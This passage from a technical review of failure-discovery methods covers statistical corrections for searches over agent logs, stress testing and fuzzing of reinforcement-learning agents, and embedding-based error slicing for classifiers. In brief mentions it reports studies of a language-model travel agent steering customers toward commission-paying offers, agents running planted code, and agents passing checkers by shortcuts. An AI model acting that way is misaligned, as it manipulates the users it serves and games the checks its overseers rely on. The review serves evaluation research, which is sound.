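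Duivesteijn applied the method to the best subgroups, up to 1,000 per search, from 20 public datasets. At the 1% level, all the subgroups passed on five datasets, 31% passed on a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, and 5% passed on a dataset of 24 contact-lens patients. These figures come from a normal curve fitted to the best scores from shuffled data, which Duivesteijn justifies with the central limit theorem. But that theorem applies to averages of many scores, and the best scores from repeated searches tend to have a longer upper tail than a normal curve. Counting the shuffles that beat the real result is safer, although it can't rank regions that beat every shuffle.

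The main drawback is computing time, since every shuffle requires a new search. Explora's search took ten hours, so a thousand shuffles would have taken more than a year.

### Bounds that hold for every subgroup at once

All these methods give a yes-or-no result for each region. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) instead gives a bound on how much worse a model does in each subgroup, with all the bounds holding simultaneously with 95% probability. A developer can then look through the groups and pick the worst one without invalidating its bound.

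The method is a bootstrap, which creates new datasets by sampling the original with replacement. For each new dataset, it recalculates the gap in every group and records the largest deviation from the original estimate, adjusted for group size. The 95th percentile of these deviations sets the margin for all groups. The collection of groups can be infinite, such as all possible ranges of a numeric attribute.

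The same technique can limit how bad an unreported region might be. In a simulated example with 4,000 data points, Cherian and Candès checked 1,275 overlapping intervals for a method that should have been right 90% of the time. They could state with 95% confidence that its success rate was at least 80.2% on every interval of a given length. The guarantee is much weaker for small groups, because below a chosen size, halving a group quadruples its margin. It also holds only for large samples of independent data points.

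Cherian and Candès offer a looser version for flagging bad groups, which controls the false discovery rate. They used it on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, to flag those of 58 demographic groups with false positive rates more than 5 points above average.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Developers often run an agent several times on each task, and those runs tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that the 50 date-field runs are 5 attempts at each of 10 tasks, and that the agent gets the same result on every attempt at a task. The 30 failures then come from 6 of the 10 tasks. Counting tasks instead of runs raises the p-value from 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.0064, the same as for the chance groups at the start.

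| How the 50 runs arose (invented data) | Failed tasks | p-value | Chance regions expected per 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 attempt each | 30 of 50 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000007 |
| 25 tasks, 2 attempts each | 15 of 25 | 0.000014 | 0.014 |
| 10 tasks, 5 attempts each | 6 of 10 | 0.0064 | 6 |
| 5 tasks, 10 attempts each | 3 of 5 | 0.058 | 58 |

Real agents are less consistent than this, so the correct value is somewhere between the first row and the row that fits the log. A standard approximation divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With 5 attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, 50 runs are equivalent to about 17 independent runs.

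The remedy is to treat each task, with all its attempts, as one unit. A bootstrap should draw whole tasks, a split should put all attempts at a task in the same half, and a shuffle should move a task's results together. Tasks built from the same template may also need to stay together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that configure software, compares models by swapping their results for whole families of related tasks. Its 14 families allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations of swaps, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16,384, or about 0.00012. Even if one model did better in every family, the difference would fail a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 groups, however many runs each family contained.

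### Wrong labels and descriptions written afterwards

None of these corrections can detect a faulty checker, because the false region it creates will pass all the tests above and recur on new tasks. Random labeling errors hide real regions by shrinking the gap in failure rates. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the apparent failure rate falls from 60% to 58% in the date-field group and rises from 20% to 26% overall, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32.

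Checker faults are common in automatically generated tasks. Huang and colleagues report that an automated reviewer examined 1,451 rounds of task construction for ProbeAgent and found 255 in which the checker enforced a requirement missing from the instructions, and 565 in which the agent could pass by taking a shortcut. The review was meant to catch such drafts before any agent was tested on them, and a developer who skips it would mistake some of the faults for failure regions.

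A Bonferroni correction can't be applied when a person or a language model reads the failures and then describes what they have in common, because nobody can count the other descriptions the reader might have written. Shuffling the labels doesn't help much either, since the transcripts often reveal which runs failed. The remaining option is to test the description on new runs that match it.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tried this with language models that search for patterns in another model's behaviour. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Without statistical tests, the search methods had average false discovery rates between 0.4 and 0.95. They then used half of the query budget for the search and half to test its proposals on new queries. This lowered the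 rates to around the target of 0.1 but also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

Their tests use e-values instead of p-values. An e-value resembles the winnings of somebody who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the pattern is absent. If the pattern is absent, the expected winnings are no more than $1. The advantage is that the false discovery guarantee holds however the patterns are related, and evidence from successive rounds can be multiplied together. The price is a higher standard of proof. With ten candidates and a target of 0.1, Benjamini–Hochberg accepts a single pattern at p = 0.01, while the basic e-value version, with a typical conversion formula, requires p = 0.000025. (Madras and colleagues use a refined version that is less strict.)

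The paper's search method, DISCO, recovers the discoveries lost to correction by adjusting, as it runs, how many patterns it tests and when it drops a weak one. On the text tasks, DISCO found 7.1 verified patterns per search. On the same budget, the best ordinary search method found 4.0 without correction and 3.0 with it. So correction doesn't have to reduce the number of findings if the search is designed around it.

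### Corrections in recent studies of agents

Several 2026 studies of agents correct for multiple comparisons, but only across fixed lists of questions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests whether methods for locating the decisive error in a transcript beat a simple guess based on position. Eight of the 30 combinations of method and benchmark looked better than the guess before correction, and six still did after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The paper does not correct its exploratory tests and acknowledges that several with p-values near 0.04 would not remain significant after correction. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) uses the same correction when testing which behaviours are associated with an agent running planted code. This is close to a search for failure modes, but the behaviours are things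 the agent did, so they could not be used to define a region in advance.

Two other papers also account for dependence. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), on how software tool design affects agents, resamples by task and corrects its seven main comparisons with Holm's procedure, a less strict form of Bonferroni with the same guarantee. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), on faulty code repairs, averages the results of all tasks from the same documented software change before testing for significance. It also reports a counting problem like the one Webb described, in which its analysis code left some hypotheses out of the Holm count. Restoring them raised one p-value from 0.088 to 0.132 but changed no conclusions.

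*TourMart* (2026) comes closest to correcting for chance findings in a real search. It searches a grid of 36 settings for those under which a travel agent built on a language model steers customers towards offers that pay it a commission. Each scenario has up to three episodes. The permutation test swaps labels for whole scenarios and records the largest effect across the grid, which accounts for both the number of settings searched and the repeated episodes. Searching a log of agent runs would require the same test with thousands of groups instead of 36 settings.

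Work that collects failures and sorts them into types is further from this standard. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) groups its confidence intervals by software repository to allow for dependence among its 1,196 failure episodes. But it notes that its data cannot separate differences in how often failures occur from differences in which failures people report. ProbeAgent tests its explanations on new tasks and counts repeated errors in one environment only once. But its threshold for a recurring error, two thirds of at least three new environments, does not change with the number of explanations it tests.

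## Searching simulators for the failures of reinforcement-learning agents

The tests in the previous section all require recorded failures, and a well-trained agent may have none in its log. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. The median version of the finished agent fell about once in 110,000 runs, so a log of 1,000 runs would have a 99% chance of containing no falls.

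From 2015, a separate line of research used simulators to generate failures instead of waiting for them. In a simulator, a crash does no damage and a program can choose the starting conditions. These searches can find individual failures very quickly, but most studies count crashes, so the number of separate failure regions found is much less certain.

### Adaptive stress testing

Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015, and Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) set out the full method in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. The method trains a second agent to make the agent under test fail by controlling the disturbances, which are the random parts of the environment, such as gusts of wind or the manoeuvres of other aircraft. The second agent looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure, because almost any system fails if the environment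 is hostile enough. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the agent's lane at the last moment.

The second agent's reward has three parts:

- At every step it receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance x in the current state s.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it pays a penalty d, the distance by which the run missed one.

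Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing sequence gets the highest total reward. Before the search has found any failure, the penalty indicates which runs came close to one.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18. For the other 82, they could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it. In a separate comparison, random simulation found no near-collisions in the same computing time as their search.

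They found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft, and some of these had a shared cause. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three receive conflicting messages and fail to separate. The developers already knew about this fault, so the search had rediscovered a real one.

The method tends to return a single failure mode because the bonus is the same for every failure. After the first failure, the search can increase its reward only by finding a more likely path, not by finding a different kind of failure. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two numbers drawn from a bell curve. The result is a failure if the second number is at least 3 and the first is either at least 3 or at most −3. The two failure regions are equally probable,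 but an optimiser can get the maximum reward from just one of them.

The most likely path may not belong to the most common kind of failure. Suppose that one kind has five times the probability density of another but fills only a hundredth as much of the space. The second kind is then 20 times as common, but the search returns the first. The variety in the aircraft results came largely from the 100 different starting conditions, and Lee and colleagues sorted the near-collisions into types by hand. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the original tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more probable failures with less computation. The objective stayed the same, so this change doesn't make the results more varied.

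### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues could tell whether an agent failed, but not how close it came to failing. They got more failures to learn from by using earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which fail much more often. The training process had already recorded those failures, so using them required no extra data collection.

A neural network learns to predict how likely an agent is to fail, given its stage of training and the starting condition. The search then draws many starting conditions at random, runs the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails. For the median agent, this took 33 runs on the humanoid task instead of 110,000, and 5 runs in a driving simulator instead of 1,000. On the humanoid task, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes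 to train the predictor.

The predictor has to rank the starting conditions well, but its probabilities don't need to be accurate. The approach works if weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, object that relying on training history limits the search's ability to find new kinds of failure. Uesato and colleagues' results with a simpler method, which replayed the exact starting conditions that had caused falls during training, show this risk. Replaying usually beat random testing on the humanoid task, but it found no failures for one of the five agents because that agent had learned to handle those cases.

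The predictor comes close to defining a failure region. For example, a developer can use it before a run to identify all starting conditions with a predicted failure probability above 1%. However, the predictor is a neural network, so it does not describe what those conditions have in common.

The predictor also helps to estimate how often the agent fails overall. The program picks risky starting conditions more often than they naturally occur, then corrects for this by giving each failure the weight

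weight(x) = (natural probability of x) / (probability with which the program picks x)

The average of these weights, counting successes as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, as long as the program can pick every condition from which the agent might fail. On the humanoid task, this estimate needed 15,000 runs to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000.

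This accuracy is limited evidence that the search reaches all kinds of failure. Uesato and colleagues argue that neglecting some kinds would make the estimates unstable, but a search that always missed a region containing half of all failures would estimate half the true rate, which is still within a factor of three. They do report that the comparison is not very sensitive to the factor chosen.

### Fuzzing

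Fuzzing is a software-testing technique that makes many small random changes to a program's inputs. Pang and colleagues applied it to agents by changing the starting condition, such as the positions of the cars on a road. Their program, MDPFuzz, works as follows:

1. Run the agent from random starting conditions for about two hours to build a pool.
2. Pick a condition from the pool, favouring those where a small change has a large effect on the agent's reward.
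3. Change it slightly and run the agent again.
4. If the agent crashes, save the condition as a failure.
5. Otherwise, add the new condition to the pool if it lowered the reward or led to an unfamiliar sequence of states.

MDPFuzz judges how familiar a new state is by fitting a Gaussian mixture model to the states it has already seen. It found 598 crashes across five agents, fuzzing each agent for 12 hours.

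*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the bell curves with a measure that takes less computation. Its program, CureFuzz, contains a network with fixed random weights and a second network that learns to copy the first one's outputs. The second network makes larger errors on states unlike those it was trained on, so its error measures novelty. On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross obstacles, CureFuzz found an average of 658 crashes, compared with 126 for MDPFuzz.

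He and colleagues also report the number of "distinct types" of crash. They divide each dimension of the state into equal bins and count every occupied cell of the resulting grid as one type, so two crashes with the same cause count as two types if they fall in different cells. The count also depends on the number of bins, which is arbitrary. For one agent in the driving simulator CARLA, CureFuzz's 295 crashes made up 10 types with 5 bins per dimension, 30 with 10 bins and 89 with 100 bins. On BipedalWalker, the number of types equals the number of crashes for every method.

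### Searching for variety directly

Quality-diversity search makes variety part of the objective. Mazouni and colleagues applied it to agents by summarising each run's behaviour in two numbers, which serve as coordinates on a grid. For a simulated lander, these might be its landing position and impact speed. In MAP-Elites, the common version, each grid cell keeps only its worst-scoring run, and the program creates new tests by altering the saved ones. This preserves different behaviours, but only if they differ in at least one of the two chosen numbers.

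Delecki and colleagues instead try to reproduce the whole distribution of failures. Their method, DiFS, uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce sequences of disturbances. The model takes a requested safety margin as input, and a margin of zero or less means failure. It first learns from random disturbances, most of which are harmless. DiFS then requests sequences with smaller margins, simulates them, and measures the actual margins. It lowers the target margin so that a fixed share of the new runs (usually half) meets it, then retrains the model on the runs with the smallest margins so far. It repeats this process until the target reaches zero.

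Delecki and colleagues score the result against 1,000 failures found by random simulation. Each of these true failures has a neighbourhood that extends to its fifth-nearest fellow failure. The two measures are

coverage = (true failures with at least one generated run in their neighbourhood) / (all true failures)

density = (average number of true-failure neighbourhoods that contain a generated run) / 5

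Coverage measures how much of the failure distribution the method reaches. Density shows whether the generated runs resemble common failures, and can exceed 1.

| Problem and method | Density | Coverage | Share of generated runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, DiFS | 0.65 | 0.88 | 67% |
| Lunar lander, adaptive stress testing | 0.11 | 0.03 | 91% |
| F-16 ground avoidance, DiFS | 0.89 | 0.98 | 69% |
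| F-16 ground avoidance, adaptive stress testing | 0.16 | 0.002 | 41% |

On the lunar lander, adaptive stress testing had the higher failure rate, but its runs came near only 3% of the true failures. A developer who compared the methods only by failure rate would choose the one that misses almost all of the failures.

Coverage is the closest measure in this literature to a discovery rate, although it counts failures instead of regions. A search with a coverage of 0.98 could still miss an entire separate region containing 2% of the failures. Measuring coverage also takes a lot of computing time. For the lunar lander, random simulation took two billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core.

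### Tests needed to find the first failure

In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) compared several of these methods on agents that rarely fail. They repeated training until they had agents that failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests. The four tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), rocking an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car) and making a simulated humanoid walk.

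Their own method, Prior Random Testing, combines an even spread of tests with a human guess about where the task is hardest. To create a test, it finds the dimension with the largest gap between existing tests and places the new value in that gap. It then keeps only the existing tests near that value and repeats this for the remaining dimensions. When comparing gaps, it halves those between two tests but not those at the edge of the range, so it tries extreme conditions early. With tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next test goes near 1.

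For three of the tasks, the natural guess is that extreme starts are the hardest, such as a cart that starts far from the centre. For Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues expected the hardest start to be at the bottom of the valley with no speed, so they remapped the edges to the middle. The table shows the mean number of tests to the first failure over 20 repetitions. G-Model, another diffusion-based method, generates starting conditions.

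| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

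The figures for random testing are noisy but plausible. An agent that fails 226 times in 100,000 tests should need about 442 random tests for its first failure, and an average over 20 repetitions has a standard error of about 22%. Differences of a few hundred tests on Lunar Lander or Humanoid may therefore be chance. On Humanoid, Prior Random Testing's lead over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search was not statistically significant. (MDPFuzz also ran there without its familiarity measure, which would have needed more than 12 days to prepare.)

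MDPFuzz's advantage over random testing on Mountain Car nearly disappears when its preparation is counted. Lin and colleagues gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz 2,000 random starting conditions that the agent had already passed, and the table does not include those runs. Including them raises MDPFuzz's total from 96 tests to about 2,096, close to the 2,177 for random testing. The preparation would probably reveal failures by itself. On Cart Pole, for example, 2,000 random tests should produce four or five failures.

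### How the reward landscape steers the search

The reward landscape, the pattern of rewards across all possible starting conditions, explains much of the table. On Mountain Car, low-reward successes surround the failure region, because the car reaches the flag more slowly as the starting conditions get harder. A search that follows falling rewards therefore reaches the failure region. MDPFuzz's tests formed a ring that matched this pattern.

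In Cart Pole, by contrast, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, whether the pole barely wobbled or nearly fell, so the reward can't show which successes came close to failure. This explains why reward guidance doesn't help, but not why MDPFuzz needs almost five times as many tests as random testing. It probably needs more because it tests small changes to conditions that the agent has already handled. If failures cluster, most of those changes will lead to another success.

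On Lunar Lander the rewards are misleading, because some successful runs from the middle of the range earn low rewards while the failures lie towards one corner. On Humanoid the rewards are a mixed guide. Some failures are next to medium-reward runs but are also surrounded by high-reward ones, and the reward-guided fuzzers sometimes found a failure quickly and sometimes needed thousands of tests.

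Prior Random Testing doesn't use rewards, so the reward landscape doesn't affect its search, but a wrong guess about where failures lie can misdirect it. In Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues guessed position −0.5, but the failures lay around −0.3. The method still needed only about a fifth as many tests as random testing. The comparison somewhat favours it, because it was the only method given human knowledge of the task.

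### Twelve hours of fuzzing

A month after the study by Lin and colleagues, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) published *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which measured something different. They ran random testing and five other methods for 12 hours each on Mountain Car, BipedalWalker and CARLA, and repeated every experiment five times. Their agents were less reliable, failing 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random tests.

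A crash counted only if a second, very reliable agent succeeded from the same starting condition. This screens out impossible tasks, but it also discards real failures that both agents share. In CARLA, the second agent failed 2.5% of random tests, so the counts may miss some real failures.

To count distinct types, Kang and colleagues reduced the crash trajectories to a few dimensions and clustered similar ones. They counted clusters of starting conditions separately. In the table, results are averages and each type is a cluster of trajectories. SeqDivFuzz is a fuzzer that stops a run early if it resembles previous ones.

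| | Mountain Car crashes | BipedalWalker crashes | BipedalWalker types | CARLA crashes | CARLA types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |

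Random testing found the second-most crashes on the two simpler tasks, and on Mountain Car it was only 2% behind MDPFuzz. On BipedalWalker, 5.6% of the tests chosen by quality-diversity search caused a crash, compared with 1.8% of random ones. But random testing was faster, running 445,000 tests in 12 hours to quality-diversity search's 132,000, so it found more crashes overall. If each test took place on a physical robot, quality-diversity search would probably find more.

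In CARLA, random testing fell behind MDPFuzz, quality-diversity search and G-Model. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the larger search space. Simulation speed probably matters too. Each CARLA run takes about 18 seconds, so all six methods completed roughly 2,000 tests and random testing lost its speed advantage. Quality-diversity search's lead over random testing is well within the variation between repetitions, while G-Model's lead is slightly smaller but varies much less.

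The ranking by number of types is quite different. MDPFuzz found the most crashes in CARLA but only two types, while random testing found about six types with roughly half as many crashes. However, two is the smallest number of clusters the clustering procedure can select, so a score of 2.0 may only mean that the procedure found no clear grouping. Kang and colleagues examined four BipedalWalker crashes from two clusters and found forward falls in one and backward falls in the other. This suggests that the clusters reflect real differences, but four crashes is a very small sample, and the clusters represent failure modes rather than failure regions.

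CureFuzz's poor results here contradict those of He and colleagues, who found that it beat MDPFuzz on every agent. One reason is that Kang and colleagues used an updated MDPFuzz, after a replication study had found that simpler rules often worked better than the original familiarity measure. CureFuzz also found exactly 1,000 crashes on BipedalWalker in every repetition, which matches the number of starting conditions in its pool, so it may have dropped each condition after one crash.

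Kang and colleagues also report that the methods found almost none of the same crash-causing starting conditions, and conclude that each method explores different regions. That may be true, but the evidence doesn't establish it, because starting conditions are continuous and two programs could search the same region for 12 hours without ever choosing identical values.

### The shapes of failure regions

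To see where failures occur, Lin and colleagues trained three agents with different algorithms for each of Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car. They ran up to 100,000 tests on each agent and plotted the results. Some failures filled solid blocks near the conditions the researchers had expected to be hardest, and similar blocks appeared for agents trained with different algorithms. Other failures were isolated points surrounded by successes.

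The blocks are failure regions that a developer can describe as ranges of starting conditions. They recur across algorithms, which suggests that they come mostly from the task and means that the human guess behind Prior Random Testing can be reused for other agents. The evidence is visual, though, and covers only nine agents. The size of a block at the edge of the range of starting conditions also depends on how far the researchers extended that range, which they had changed for all three tasks.

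An isolated failure is not a failure region, because the agent mostly succeeds under nearby conditions. Evenly spread tests find some of these failures, but no description of the nearby conditions would predict them.

The plots also show that a search can find many failures but miss a region. In Cart Pole, quality-diversity search found no failures among carts that started at the far left with no speed, although the agent did fail there. After finding its first failures, the program had concentrated on altering those. Lin and colleagues expect that more tests would hardly help. If so, the count of failures would keep rising while the discovery rate stayed the same.

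Kang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that some failures are unstable. They retrained the BipedalWalker agent on crashes found by SeqDivFuzz and tested it again on 1,000 random starting conditions. It failed 1.6% of them, the same rate as before, but the original agent had passed most of the conditions that the retrained agent failed (1.4% of all conditions). The failures mostly moved, which fits isolated points better than failures coming mainly from a stable block, because retraining should have removed those or left them in place.

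Lin and colleagues could not map the shapes for Humanoid, whose starting condition has 47 dimensions. Testing only two values per dimension would require 2⁴⁷ tests, or about 140 trillion (the paper gives 10¹¹, which is too low). At about 0.3 seconds per test, that would take 1.4 million years.

They plotted the Humanoid failures in two dimensions, choosing from 1,081 pairs of dimensions the one in which the failures clustered most tightly. With so many pairs to choose from, some of the clustering may be due to chance. Repeating the selection with shuffled failure labels could measure how much. In this many dimensions, evenly spread tests can't reveal a region's outline, so a developer needs a method that finds the few dimensions that matter. One option is to fit rules or clusters to the failures, as other researchers have done for trained policies.

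## Grouping errors by learned similarity, 2019–2026

Rule searches can use only recorded attributes, and photographs and text come with very few. A hospital's dataset may record a patient's age and diagnosis but not what else is visible in the X-ray. From 2019, researchers studying image classifiers turned to embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network computes to represent images. Similar images get similar embeddings, so a program can look for groups of similar images with many errors without anyone naming an attribute first.

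*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The chance that it ranked a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without was 0.87 overall, 0.94 when the patient had a chest drain, and 0.77 when there was no drain. Drains treat collapsed lungs, so the classifier did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. The data did not record drains, and no recorded attribute would have revealed the pattern, which a radiologist noticed only by looking through the errors.

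Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tried to find such groups automatically. They took the network's internal numbers for each test image and applied k-means, which splits points into k groups so that each point lies close to its group's average. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 84% of the low-error group had drains, compared with 17% of the high-error group. On bone X-rays, the same procedure found almost nothing. For example, metal hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group.

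### The common recipe

Most later methods follow the same four steps:

1. Embed each input, using either the network under test or an outside one.
2. Reduce the embedding from hundreds of numbers to fewer, which makes grouping easier and faster.
3. Group the inputs, giving some weight to the model's errors.
4. Describe each group, either by showing examples to a person or by matching the group to a phrase.

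Ordinary clustering ignores errors and would group the inputs by subject, such as cats and dogs. The methods below differ mainly in how errors enter the third step. *CASPER* (2026), which prioritises slices for retesting systems built on language models, describes several more methods of this type. One of them reduces the dimensionality of the embeddings and then fits an error-aware mixture model.

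### GEORGE

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE to find a classifier's weakest hidden groups, so that the classifier could be retrained to do better on them. GEORGE reduces the classifier's own embeddings with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together, and clusters each class separately. Standard clustering often missed small groups, even well-separated ones, and the classifier tends to fail on small groups. GEORGE therefore splits its clusters further than a standard criterion suggests, then filters out splits that look spurious.

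Sohoni and colleagues have a good argument for using the classifier's own embeddings. The classifier bases its final decision only on these embeddings, so if it is more accurate on one hidden group than another, the two groups' embeddings must differ. But that difference may only separate right answers from wrong ones, not one cause of error from another.

GEORGE was tested on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In every trial, one cluster contained at least 91% of the waterbirds photographed over land, but these birds could make up as little as 19% of the cluster. Because the other images diluted the errors, the classifier's accuracy was 76.8% on its worst cluster, compared with 63.3% on its worst true group and 97.3% overall.

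Clusters this impure would confuse a person reading them, but retraining with them still raised accuracy on the worst group from 63.3% to 76.2%. GEORGE also found a group that no one had specified in advance. In 70% of trials on photographs of skin lesions, it isolated a cluster of benign lesions in which at least 77% had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The classifier did worse on lesions that had needed a biopsy.

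### Spotlight

GEORGE can't find a weakness that spans several classes, because it never puts two classes in the same cluster. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, dropped the division into classes and searched the embedding space directly for areas with high loss. A spotlight has a centre μ and a width set by τ. Each input i, with embedding xᵢ, gets the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

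The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. The program moves and resizes the spotlight to maximise the weighted average loss,

Σ kᵢ × lossᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S

Without the minimum total weight S, the spotlight would shrink onto the single input with the highest loss. d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. This minimum also makes small regions harder to isolate. A region containing 1% of the images can supply at most half of the required weight, so the rest must come from other images. To find the next weakness, the program reduces the losses of the inputs already in the spotlight and searches again.

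On Amazon reviews, the first spotlight found reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English consistently classified as negative. The individual reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, such as a complaint with a four- or five-star rating. Requiring similar inputs to fail together filters out much of this noise.

The numerical test was weaker than these examples. On three of four datasets, the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any cluster from ordinary clustering. This shows that the optimiser works, but average loss does not measure coherence. d'Eon and colleagues judged coherence by looking at the results, and they report two datasets where the benefit was unclear.

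### Domino

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, changed both the embedding and the grouping. Their embeddings come from networks such as CLIP, which was trained on images with captions and places pictures and phrases in the same space. Domino reduces these to 128 numbers and fits a mixture model, which assumes that every input comes from one of several hidden groups. Each group j has a typical embedding z, a typical mix of true labels y and a typical mix of predictions ŷ. The program chooses the groups that maximise

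Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

The exponent γ is the weight on errors. Suppose a prediction makes up 75% of one group and 25% of another. An input with that prediction fits the first group three times better when γ is 1. At γ = 10, the setting in the paper, it fits about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times better, so only a strong difference in the embedding can outweigh it. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when the groups look incoherent and to raise it when the model doesn't underperform on them. They had tried simply adding the loss to the embedding as one more number, but this often failed, probably because the other numbers outweighed it.

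Domino fits 25 groups and returns those where the overall proportions of true and predicted labels differ most. A group with equal numbers of false alarms and misses would show no difference, but Domino tends to put these errors in separate groups. To describe a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average for the most common class, and finds the phrase that best matches the result.

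The test used 1,235 classifiers, each trained on data altered to contain very few examples of one subclass, a misleading correlation, or wrong labels in one subclass. Domino identified the planted slice in 36% of these settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named it exactly in 35%. For the misleading correlations, a much simpler baseline that grouped inputs only by true and predicted label did better. If a classifier relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the cases it misses will have no drain, so the group of missed cases is already close to the planted slice.

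### PlaneSpot

Plumb and colleagues kept the embedding from drowning out the errors by reducing its dimensions. Their method, PlaneSpot, works on one class at a time and reduces the classifier's embeddings to two coordinates, each scaled from 0 to 1. It then adds a third coordinate, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight w. With only three coordinates, the errors meaningfully affect the distances between points. Confidence also distinguishes a narrow success from a comfortable one, which a pass or fail label can't do.

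PlaneSpot fits bell-shaped clusters to these points and chooses their number with a criterion that penalises extra clusters. Several weaknesses known from earlier studies were visible on the map, but many appeared as tiny or oddly shaped patches that standard clustering would probably miss. Plumb and colleagues therefore suggest letting people draw the groups on the map themselves.

### How the weight on errors changes the groups

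Nine invented runs of the web agent illustrate the effect of w in a simplified version of PlaneSpot. Each run has a map coordinate, based on the page where it starts, and a second coordinate, which is w if the agent fails and 0 if it succeeds. On the map, the three runs that start on news articles are at 0, 1 and 2, the two that start on shop pages without a date field are both at 6, and the four that start on shop pages with a date field are at 9, 10, 10 and 11. The agent fails in the runs at 0, 9 and 11 and in one of the two runs at 10.

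The program splits the runs into two groups and minimises the total squared distance to the group averages:

cost = spread in position + w² × spread in outcome

| Grouping (invented data) | Failure rates | Spread in position | Spread in outcome | Cost at w = 0 | Cost at w = 5 | Cost at w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles / all shop pages | 1 of 3 / 3 of 6 | 25.3 | 2.17 | **25.3** | 79.5 | 242 |
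| No date field / date field | 1 of 5 / 3 of 4 | 34.0 | 1.55 | 34.0 | **72.8** | 189 |
| Successes / failures | 0 of 5 / 4 of 4 | 129 | 0 | 129 | 129 | **129** |

With no weight on errors, the program separates articles from shops and puts the date-field pages in a larger group. At w = 5 it isolates the date-field pages, including the successful run. At w = 10 it groups all the failures together. That group includes an unrelated news article and leaves out the successful date-field run, yet its 100% failure rate makes it look like the best discovery in the table. Here a single setting produces the selection effect. The program can't use the cost to choose w, because costs at different weights aren't comparable.

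### Which embedding to use

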